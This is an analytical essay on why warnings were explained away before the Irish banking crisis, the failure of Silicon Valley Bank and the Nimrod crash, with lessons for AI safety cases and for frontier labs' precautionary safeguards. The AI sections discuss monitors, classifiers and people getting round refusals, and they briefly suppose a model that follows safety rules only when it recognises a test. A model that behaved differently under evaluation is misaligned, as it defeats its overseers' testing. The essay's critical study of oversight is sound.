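Irish banks lent heavily for houses and commercial property until prices peaked around the end of 2006. In September 2008 the government had to guarantee the banks' debts. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) examines why the central bank and the financial regulator had not prevented the crisis. Patrick Honohan was by then governor of the central bank, so he was reviewing his own institution's record under its previous leadership.

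The two authorities published a joint financial stability report every year. The table gives the reports' estimates of how far house prices were above a sustainable level.

| Method | Around the start of 2004 | Mid-2005 | Mid-2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices relative to rents, new houses | 55% | 64% | 67% |
| Prices relative to rents, second-hand houses | 63% | 70% | 73% |
| Prices relative to rents, adjusted for interest rates | 6–35% | 11–35% | 14–45% |
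| Statistical model of supply and demand | No clear excess | No clear excess | No clear excess |

The first method divides house prices by rents and compares the result with the average for 1980 to 1995. A house that is 70% too expensive on this measure would have to fall in price by 41% to return to that average. This crude method ignores interest rates, and cheap borrowing can justify a higher price. The third row adjusts for interest rates and still shows an excess in every period.

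In its 2004 report, the central bank cited the more complex statistical model, which did not yield conclusive evidence of overvaluation. But that model used the size of the average mortgage as an input, so it was poorly suited to detecting a bubble caused by lending. If banks double the amount they lend on each house and buyers bid up prices to match, such a model can treat the higher prices as normal. A different model, which related prices to incomes and interest rates, put overvaluation at 15% by the end of 2005 and 33% by mid-2007.

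In November 2007 the annual report still predicted a "soft landing", in which the property market would slow without a crash. Honohan and colleagues found that no calculation supported this forecast and that the central bank had internal evidence against it. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of the banking inquiry by the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament), similarly found that almost everyone adopted the soft-landing theory without substantial test or challenge.

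The authorities also relied on stress tests, which estimate what banks would lose in a bad year. In one kind, the authorities described a downturn and each bank calculated its own losses. The downturn was too mild, and no bank had a reliable model based on Irish data for estimating the losses. The banks also tended to be optimistic, and their tests were still reassuring in the summer of 2008. In a second kind, the authorities calculated the losses themselves, but they did not assume enough stress either.

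The published results were averages, which can hide a bank that is about to fail. Suppose that ten banks are the same size, and nine have capital worth 10% of their assets while the tenth has 1%. The average is 9.1%, which looks healthy, but the tenth bank could fail and frighten the investors who lend to the other nine. Ireland's weakest bank, Anglo Irish Bank, had lent fast to a small group of property developers, yet it received fairly favourable assessments until shortly before the crisis. Inspectors had noticed its many interest-only loans and its reliance on personal guarantees, but they did not class any problem there as high priority until April 2008.

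The Irish regulator had at most two people supervising each major bank. In mid-2005 it took its staff off drafting the stability reports, partly because they were busy introducing Basel II, the rules that let banks use their own risk models. Honohan and colleagues thought the banks' loans were too simple to need such models.

Doubters at the central bank could also look to the IMF for reassurance, since it concluded in 2006 that the outlook for Ireland's financial system was positive. That conclusion should have counted for little as a second opinion, because the IMF's evaluators found that the Fund had largely relied on euro-area authorities' own assessments of their financial sectors. The IMF's positive view may therefore have partly reflected the Irish authorities' own confidence.

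Honohan and colleagues blamed the authorities' deference to banks and fear that firm action would make Irish banks lose business or cause the crash it was meant to prevent. In 2006, after long debate, the authorities raised the capital that banks had to hold against the riskiest mortgages, but only modestly. They never seriously considered banning mortgages for the full price of a house.

*Misjudging Risk* (2011) is the report of Ireland's Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector, led by the Finnish official Peter Nyberg. It describes groupthink within institutions and "herding" between them, as other banks lowered their standards to keep up with Anglo Irish Bank's profits. Most of the people interviewed said they had seen no major problem except a shortage of ready funding until the end of 2007 or later. They had expected a soft landing at worst, and foreign banks were doing the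 same things. A minority said that dissent was difficult and that they might have lost their jobs or reputations over it.

The commission found it hard to judge how strong those pressures were. After a disaster, people have reasons to claim either that nobody could have known or that they privately had doubts. If the majority who said they had no doubts were telling the truth, protecting dissenters would have helped only a little.

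Ireland also had simple limits on how much a bank could lend to one sector of the economy. Banks exceeded them, and the regulator generally knew. The limits did not rely on a forecast of house prices, but they could restrain lending only if the regulator enforced them. The commission concluded that a financial system should be as stable as possible even when its regulators are not always alert.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

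Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. It failed on 10 March 2023, and the Federal Reserve (2023), one of its supervisors, published a review on 28 April. The bank had put much of its customers' money into government-backed securities that paid a fixed rate of interest for many years. These securities carried little risk of default, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose.

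Duration measures the size of that fall. A security with a duration of 6.2 years, the average for the bank's largest group of such holdings, loses roughly 6.2% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits partly offset the loss. If customers leave their money in place at a low rate of interest, the bank has cheap funding for longer, and that is worth more when rates are high. The bank therefore has to assume how long they will stay:

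fall in the bank's equity = rate rise × (assets × their duration − deposits × their duration)

Suppose a hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity, and its limit is a 30% fall in equity if interest rates rise by two percentage points. Its assets have a duration of four years, so they would lose $8 billion in value. If the bank assumes its deposits have a duration of one year, they offset $1.8 billion of that loss, and equity falls by 62%. If it assumes three years instead, they offset $5.4 billion, and equity falls by 26%. The change in assumption brings the bank within its limit, although its securities and customers are the same.

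Silicon Valley Bank's board had set limits on interest-rate risk, and the bank had breached the long-term limits on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve, managers responded in April 2022 by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would last, without reducing the risk. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. When the bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding, it changed the assumptions in those tests too.

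Assuming that deposits will stay longer can be reasonable, because many customers do leave money in a bank for years. But the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* records that about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so most of the money deposited there was at risk if the bank failed. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after.

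The supervisors had their own warnings:

| Date | What Federal Reserve staff did |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Noted in an internal report that the bank was in breach of a limit on interest-rate risk |
| June 2022 | Listed it among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their core capital |
| Second half of 2022 | Continued to warn about interest rates, with growing concern about access to funding |
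| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding about how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |

The Federal Reserve reviewers counted 31 open supervisory findings at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but it failed before they did. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve its risk management, but never delivered it. The reviewers blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also faulted supervisors for underestimating the bank's problems and for being too slow to make it fix the ones they had found.

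The Irish central bank at least published the high ratio of house prices to rents alongside its reasons for discounting it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed the assumptions behind their calculation, so a director who saw only the new result might not have known there had been a warning. Reporting the result under both the old and new assumptions would have exposed the change.

Still, the original warning had a mixed record. By April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had breached its limits on and off for about five years without failing. A manager could have cited this as evidence that the limits were too strict, much as an American official in 2006 could have dismissed a credit warning that had been active since 2002.

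### The warnings that nobody reviewed

All three reviews followed a failure, so they offer little evidence about warnings that people were right to dismiss. For example, a regulator's staff might explain away 150 warnings in ten years, and the government might order reviews of the ten banks that then failed. Each review would find that somebody raised a warning and somebody else gave a mistaken reason for ignoring it. Anyone who read only those reviews might conclude that dismissing a warning is nearly always an error, but the staff were right 140 times out of 150. Their mistakes may still have been too expensive. Since one in 15 dismissed warnings was followed by a failure, acting on all of them would have been worthwhile if each prevented failure saved more than 15 times the cost of one response.

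The IMF's most persistent warning in these years was that the dollar might collapse because the United States was borrowing so much from abroad. Instead, investors bought dollars for safety during the crisis. Economists who had dismissed the warning were right, but no inquiry examined their reasoning.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, makes the problem worse. It affects which warnings reviewers select and how clear those warnings seem. The IMF's confidential briefings covered housing, but also oil prices, inflation and avian flu, and a reader in 2005 did not know which to take most seriously. Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge having the benefit of hindsight, as do the Federal Reserve reviewers, who finished in less than seven weeks.

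Some of the reviews' criticisms hold up because a careful reader could have made them at the time. The IMF had no data showing where mortgage risk had gone. The Irish forecast of a soft landing had no calculation behind it, and the housing model treated larger mortgages as a reason for higher prices. Findings such as groupthink or a failure to appreciate the danger depend much more on knowing what happened next. But even a flaw that was visible at the time is a useful warning sign only if it is rarer in arguments about banks that turn out to be safe, and a review of one failure cannot establish that.

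To find out, researchers would have to select cases by the alarm instead of the outcome. They could take every bank that crossed a fixed threshold in a given period, including those that survived, and collect the explanations that its managers and supervisors wrote at the time. Readers who did not know which banks had failed would then judge how persuasive each explanation was and whether evidence supported its main claim. The researchers would also have to record how each bank responded to the alarm, because some may have survived only because they acted. The June 2022 list of banks with large unrealised losses would be a good place to start. Some banks on it ranked above Silicon Valley Bank, though all of those were smaller.

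Such a study need not be enormous. Suppose that 90% of safe banks and 60% of dangerous ones can produce a persuasive explanation, the same invented figures used earlier for AI developers. Researchers would then need about 32 banks of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one alarm in ten precedes a failure, they would need about 320 alarms to find 32 failures, which they could compare with a random sample of 32 survivors. The comparison would measure how much an explanation should change the odds of danger, but the starting odds would have to come from the full set of alarms. The research on credit booms already counts both false and correct alarms, but it does not record the explanations.

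### Whether the reforms worked

Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues recommended that the IMF protect dissenting staff, examine finance more closely and be more willing to err on the side of stressing risks. IMF staff agreed with most of this but objected that the last change could produce routine lists of dangers and more false alarms, which governments would learn to ignore. Officials in member countries had already complained to the evaluators about a "laundry list of warnings" that did not indicate how likely or urgent each one was.

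Similar advice had failed before. A 1995 review of the IMF's work on Mexico found that the Fund's culture discouraged frank discussion of risks, and a 1999 review urged managers to support staff who gave frank advice. After the financial crisis, the Fund extended its vulnerability ratings to advanced economies and made regular assessments compulsory for the largest financial centres. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) nevertheless concluded that more "can and should be done" about recurring problems.

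*IMF Financial Surveillance* (Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues, 2019) found that the Fund's monitoring of financial systems had improved substantially but unevenly. Spending on this monitoring was only around its mid-2000s level, and no major crisis had yet tested the changes. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisors' approach had not kept up with the bank's growing risks and recommended that they reassess it.

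Pressure on IMF staff had not disappeared by 2022. Nearly one in five said in an internal survey that superiors had "unduly" influenced their work (Gold, 2022, *Staffers complain of 'undue influence' as IMF pledges safeguards*). In a 2009 survey of one department, just under half of the economists agreed that colleagues considered and listened to their ideas. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so we cannot tell from them whether disagreeing had become easier.

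## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

The IMF and the Irish central bank explained warnings away in ordinary reports, where a weak step was easy to miss. A formal safety case should expose weak steps, because its authors have to tie each claim to evidence. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, about 18 months after it was finished, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review of the wider causes led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

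### A fire that may have needed no broken part

XV230 had just refuelled in the air. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve on one tank, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment beside another tank. A duct in that compartment carried air from the engines at about 400°C. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no fire-extinguishing system.

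The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that quite possibly nothing on the aircraft failed. The valve and the duct both worked as designed and were dangerous only together. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Haddon-Cave agreed that the fuel might have come from elsewhere, perhaps a leaking pipe coupling, but had no doubt that the hot duct ignited it. The safety case therefore needed to address the duct wherever the fuel came from.

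### Who built the safety case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet wrote the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

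BAE Systems listed the aircraft's hazards and was supposed to rate each one and show that it was under control. When the company handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% were "unclassified", meaning nobody had rated them. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both open and unclassified.

According to the review's executive summary, reprinted by the training firm Parallel Project Training, BAE Systems deliberately hid how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, then rated H73 "Tolerable".

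Anyone with the reports could have calculated the share of hazards left open, which was 40%, without knowing anything about aircraft. This crude indicator would not have shown which hazard mattered most, and it is hard to know how unusual that share was without figures from other safety cases. But it was enough to show that the analysis did not yet support the conclusion.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork that recorded what they already knew. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and that few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

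### Leaks and a burst duct

The Nimrod also had a simple warning indicator, the rate of fuel leaks. In JPT's *A "Normal" Accident*, the engineer Howard Duhon reports that fuel-system leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, but nobody tracked the trend.

The safety case estimated the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. In 2000, fuel leaks occurred at a rate of 3,500 per million flying hours, and the fuel system had more than 400 couplings. Assuming nearly all the leaks came from couplings, the true rate was about nine times the estimate if the estimate was for a single coupling (3,500 divided by 400), and about 3,500 times the estimate if it was for the whole aircraft. Checking the maintenance records would have revealed the error in either case.

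People tolerated the leaks because of a belief that Duhon describes as common in the military, that eliminating sources of ignition would prevent fires. This belief justified discounting the leaks only if nothing near the fuel could ignite it. The hot duct could, and the safety case had not resolved that hazard.

In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct burst in a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Chapter 13 of the review also criticises managers for failing to analyse earlier duct failures, even though a 1998 report had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the safety of the old fleet.

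Neither warning pointed directly to the most likely cause. If Haddon-Cave was right, the fuel came from an overflow, not a leaking coupling, and the duct on XV230 was intact. Replacing every worn seal might not have saved the aircraft. Asking what would happen if fuel reached the duct probably would have saved it, because protecting the duct would have helped wherever the fuel came from. A warning can therefore be useful even when it points to the wrong fault, if people respond by examining the hazard more broadly.

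### Haddon-Cave's recommendations

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases. Outside consultants wrote long, obscure documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the procedure instead of the substance. The review recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case covering its whole life. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the safety case a "risk case", to stress that its purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety.

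The ministry accepted only some of this. Its equipment organisation, Defence Equipment & Support, credits the review with the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. The authority's manual makes operators responsible for identifying hazards and describes the errors made with the Nimrod at length, but it still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that an aircraft is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases.

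A short safety case could have repeated the same false claims about the duct, but QinetiQ would have had less excuse for not reading it, and a mechanic could have corrected it more easily. The advice to write safety cases in-house is less useful for AI, because frontier developers already write their own.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to discount the rest. She sees this as a problem that better workmanship would not solve. Engineers who have to show that an aircraft is safe will find supporting evidence, because there is nearly always some. She recommends that they look for ways the aircraft could be unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports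 research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

The earlier example of 130 AI models that set off an alarm, 90 safe and 40 dangerous, shows why it matters whether a team argues for safety or looks for flaws. A persuasive safety argument lowered the chance of danger from 31% to 23%. Suppose a separate team looks for serious flaws instead. It finds them in 28 of the 40 dangerous models and mistakenly reports them in 9 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 93 models in which it finds nothing, 12 are dangerous, or 13%. Of the 37 in which it reports a flaw, 28 are dangerous, or 76%. Both results are more informative than the safety argument, but only because the team is good at finding flaws. If it reported flaws in only a tenth of the dangerous models, as it does for safe ones, the chance of danger would stay at 31% whatever it reported.

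Leveson (2014) argued on a system safety mailing list that a required process avoids confirmation bias because a company does not choose which evidence to show its regulator. This seems too optimistic, since people following a required process still have to decide what counts as a hazard and how likely it is. BAE Systems searched for hazards and listed a fire at the duct, although it missed the danger from the overflow valve. The greater failure was that nobody finished analysing the hazards it had found.

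### Why indicators need arguments

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate Britain's offshore oil industry, accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias but objects in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod. He says British and Australian offshore regulators counter the bias by rigorously challenging each safety case. He adds that fixed rules have the same weakness, because whoever writes them is also claiming that a company that follows them will be safe. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

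The absence of warnings cannot replace a safety argument. If fires occur at a rate of r per flying hour, the chance of seeing none in H hours is e^(−rH), which falls to 5% when r × H is about 3. A clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/H. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire, the true rate could still be one per 100,000 hours. At 10,000 flying hours a year, that would be an average of one fire every ten years.

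For the most critical systems, engineers aim for failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers therefore have to argue from how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This short argument is stronger evidence than any number of reactors that have not exploded.

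Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what a test measures from what people want to know. A developer might find that its model refused all 2,000 harmful requests in a test, but people want to know whether attackers can get harmful help from the model. To conclude that they can't, the developer needs a reason to believe that the 2,000 requests resemble what attackers would try. A threshold on a test score relies on a similar assumption, even if nobody writes it down.

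### Recording doubts as defeaters

To counter confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to record "defeaters" in the safety case itself, which are reasons why some part of the argument might be wrong. Before calling the case finished, the authors must either refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a reviewer can see which doubts the authors have considered.

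The table applies the method to the Nimrod. The first three claims are errors that the Military Aviation Authority found in the safety case, and the last is the assumption behind the case.

| Claim or assumption | Possible defeater | What a check would have found |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment may have no such system | It had neither detection nor suppression |
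| The hot duct is in use only when engines start | Crews may use it at other times | It was routinely in use throughout flights, to supply air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cool | Some of the insulation may be missing or damaged | It had gaps, bare sections and areas in poor condition |
| The fleet has flown safely for 30 years | The aircraft or its use may have changed | Permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, and the fleet flew more intensively from the late 1990s |

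None of these checks required hindsight. A mechanic or crew member could have answered most of the questions in minutes. But defeaters help only if somebody thinks of them, and the Nimrod safety case missed the overflow valve.

H73 was in effect a defeater, since it recorded an unresolved doubt about the duct. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, the case's writers could not have finished it while H73 was open, but they could still have closed H73 by accepting the risk. The ministry's team did roughly that when it rated H73 "Tolerable". Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest counter-cases, in which somebody argues for the opposite conclusion. A counter-case for the Nimrod would have given somebody the job of explaining how the duct could start a fire, which is close to what Leveson recommends.

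### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) found that the main review of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and that reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that the claim had no source and that North Sea figures did not support it. But the figures Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory there, so they cannot show whether accidents became rarer afterwards.

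Wilkinson also cites a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. The study reviewed perceived benefits, so it is better evidence that companies found the exercise useful than that it prevented accidents.

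Accidents are too rare for an easy comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases. Suppose safety cases halve the accident rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow two groups long enough to expect about 47 accidents without safety cases and 24 with them. If the group without safety cases had one accident per 100,000 hours, each group would have to operate for 4.7 million hours.

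Habli and colleagues therefore propose measuring earlier effects as well. In one possible study, researchers would compare a safety case for aircraft software with two alternatives, a detailed list of hazards and the documents an industry standard requires. They would use surveys and observation to see which method most improved engineers' understanding of how software failures lead to danger, and then count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues think it plausible that a rigorous argument would help with a new kind of system, such as an aircraft that taxis by itself, but make little difference for familiar braking software.

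The question cannot be answered from the Nimrod review, because it examined one aircraft that crashed. Many aircraft that never crashed may also have had long safety cases written by consultants. Duhon mentions the sociologist Diane Vaughan's observation that engineering projects that go well are often as chaotic inside as those that go badly. The false claims about the duct are better evidence against the Nimrod's safety case than its length or who wrote it, because they would have been false even if XV230 had not crashed.

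### What AI safety cases lack

Feakins and colleagues argue that most proposed safety cases for frontier AI start too late. In these proposals, developers try to show that a finished model is safe to release, mainly by testing it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its dangers throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards before training, record how each later decision reduced them, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the model.

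One of their examples concerns a model that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

1. The model learns relevant facts from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove them all.
2. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but some people will get round the refusals.
3. The developer adds training that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
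4. A named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

This shows who accepted the risk and why, which was unclear for much of the Nimrod's safety case, but not how large the remaining risk is. Adding a defeater at the third step would help, because the model might follow the rules only when it recognises a test.

The decision at the fourth step is also difficult. British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe could make the expected harm seem infinite. They think the British standard eases this problem, but it doesn't seem to solve it, since no cost would be disproportionate to the benefit of preventing an infinite harm. A developer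 would first have to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum acceptable probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby focus more on what surrounds the model. In the company and government frameworks they examined, developers mostly tested a model and then adjusted it, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They recommend separate guards, simple components that check the model's behaviour and that engineers can verify much more thoroughly than the model. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to monitor all use of its models as autonomous agents is a step in this direction, although a monitor that is itself a learned model would not give the strong assurance they want. They also want developers to plan how to detect and recover from a mistaken decision to release a model.

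Bloomfield and Rushby's other main complaint is that the frameworks cover too few hazards. Developers concentrate on malicious use of very capable future systems, but minor errors by ordinary AI can also become intolerable when millions of people use it. A general-purpose model has no single setting in which to look for hazards, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying a range of representative uses in detail.

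The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave already condemned. Their reply is fair as a description of good practice, but if every failed safety case counts as improper, no accident can be evidence against the method.

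Feakins and colleagues also point out that the usual argument for AI safety cases depends on other dangerous industries using them. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 one, had already called the evidence from those industries weak.

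## AI safeguards switched on without proof of danger, 2025–2026

Several times in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not tell whether a model had become dangerous, and added safeguards as if it had. The Nimrod team, by contrast, rated an unresolved hazard as tolerable.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025)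 gives the results.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

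But groups this small give a very uncertain ratio. If the internet-only group's true average were 22%, the ratio would be 2.86, above the 2.8 threshold. Within the published margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. If those margins are 95% intervals, Anthropic would have needed roughly 20 to 30 times as many participants to reliably distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from 2.8.

The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% was considered reassuring and one above 80% a sign of danger. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it still made errors that would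 have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for the stricter protections. It also did not know how much a better written plan would help in a real attack, or how much practical laboratory skill an attacker would still need.

The test scores were only part of the reason for the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to apply these protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the weapons-related tests, and Anthropic wanted practice with the protections before they became essential. Only very reassuring new results could have changed that plan.

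The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only content about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and made the model harder to steal. The company described the extra computing required as "moderate" and accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate requests. It said it might switch the protections off if it found that Opus 4 did not need them.

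### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run programs for its users. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Because the threshold has no numerical cutoff, staff compared the model's scores with those of experts and earlier models.

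| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | All the models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% |
| Open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions about obscure practical knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | 63% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and 80% is the experts' consensus score |
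| Ten questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5 |

No single result here looks alarming. OpenAI acted because its previous models had already been close to High, and several small improvements together could take a model across the threshold. This is a sensible way to apply a threshold stated in words, because otherwise staff could keep dismissing the latest improvement as too small to matter.

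OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and put a two-stage monitor on all of its traffic. The first stage picks out conversations about biology, and the second decides whether their content is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Ordinary requests are easier to classify, but far fewer of them are dangerous. If one biology conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, and the monitor caught 84% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 119 false flags for each correct one.

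In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the release, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own standard for securing a High model, and said the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

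Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August 2025, covers the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level above that threshold. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, states that further analysis showed the model had not.

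In between, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for these weapons. It did notably better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another, so the alert stopped even though these scores showed no sign that the models had become less capable. Google says the new rules are better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be true. It kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, which limits the damage if the new threshold is too lenient.

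Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think and 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The older set is therefore nearly saturated, and the newer one does not yet show how far a model is from success. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable again and also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to Google's model card as quoted by ConductAtlas.

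The alerts for the three earlier models were false as early notice of the critical level, because the next model assessed did not reach that level. But an alert triggered by every new model could also be an early sign of a slowly building danger, as the US credit warning that began in 2002 was.

In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" below some of its critical capability levels. For weapons, the lower level concerns "significant" harm and the higher one "severe" harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google does not explain how the two differ in practice. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether staff have put a model at the right level.

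### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's response to its next major alarm was much more restrictive. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for hacking, but did not put it on general sale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic gave access to a few major technology companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The programme cost more than $100 million, and most of Anthropic's customers could not use the model.

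Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested the model independently, agreed that it was an advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on isolated hacking exercises and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But the simulated networks were vulnerable, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, the ability that would matter most.

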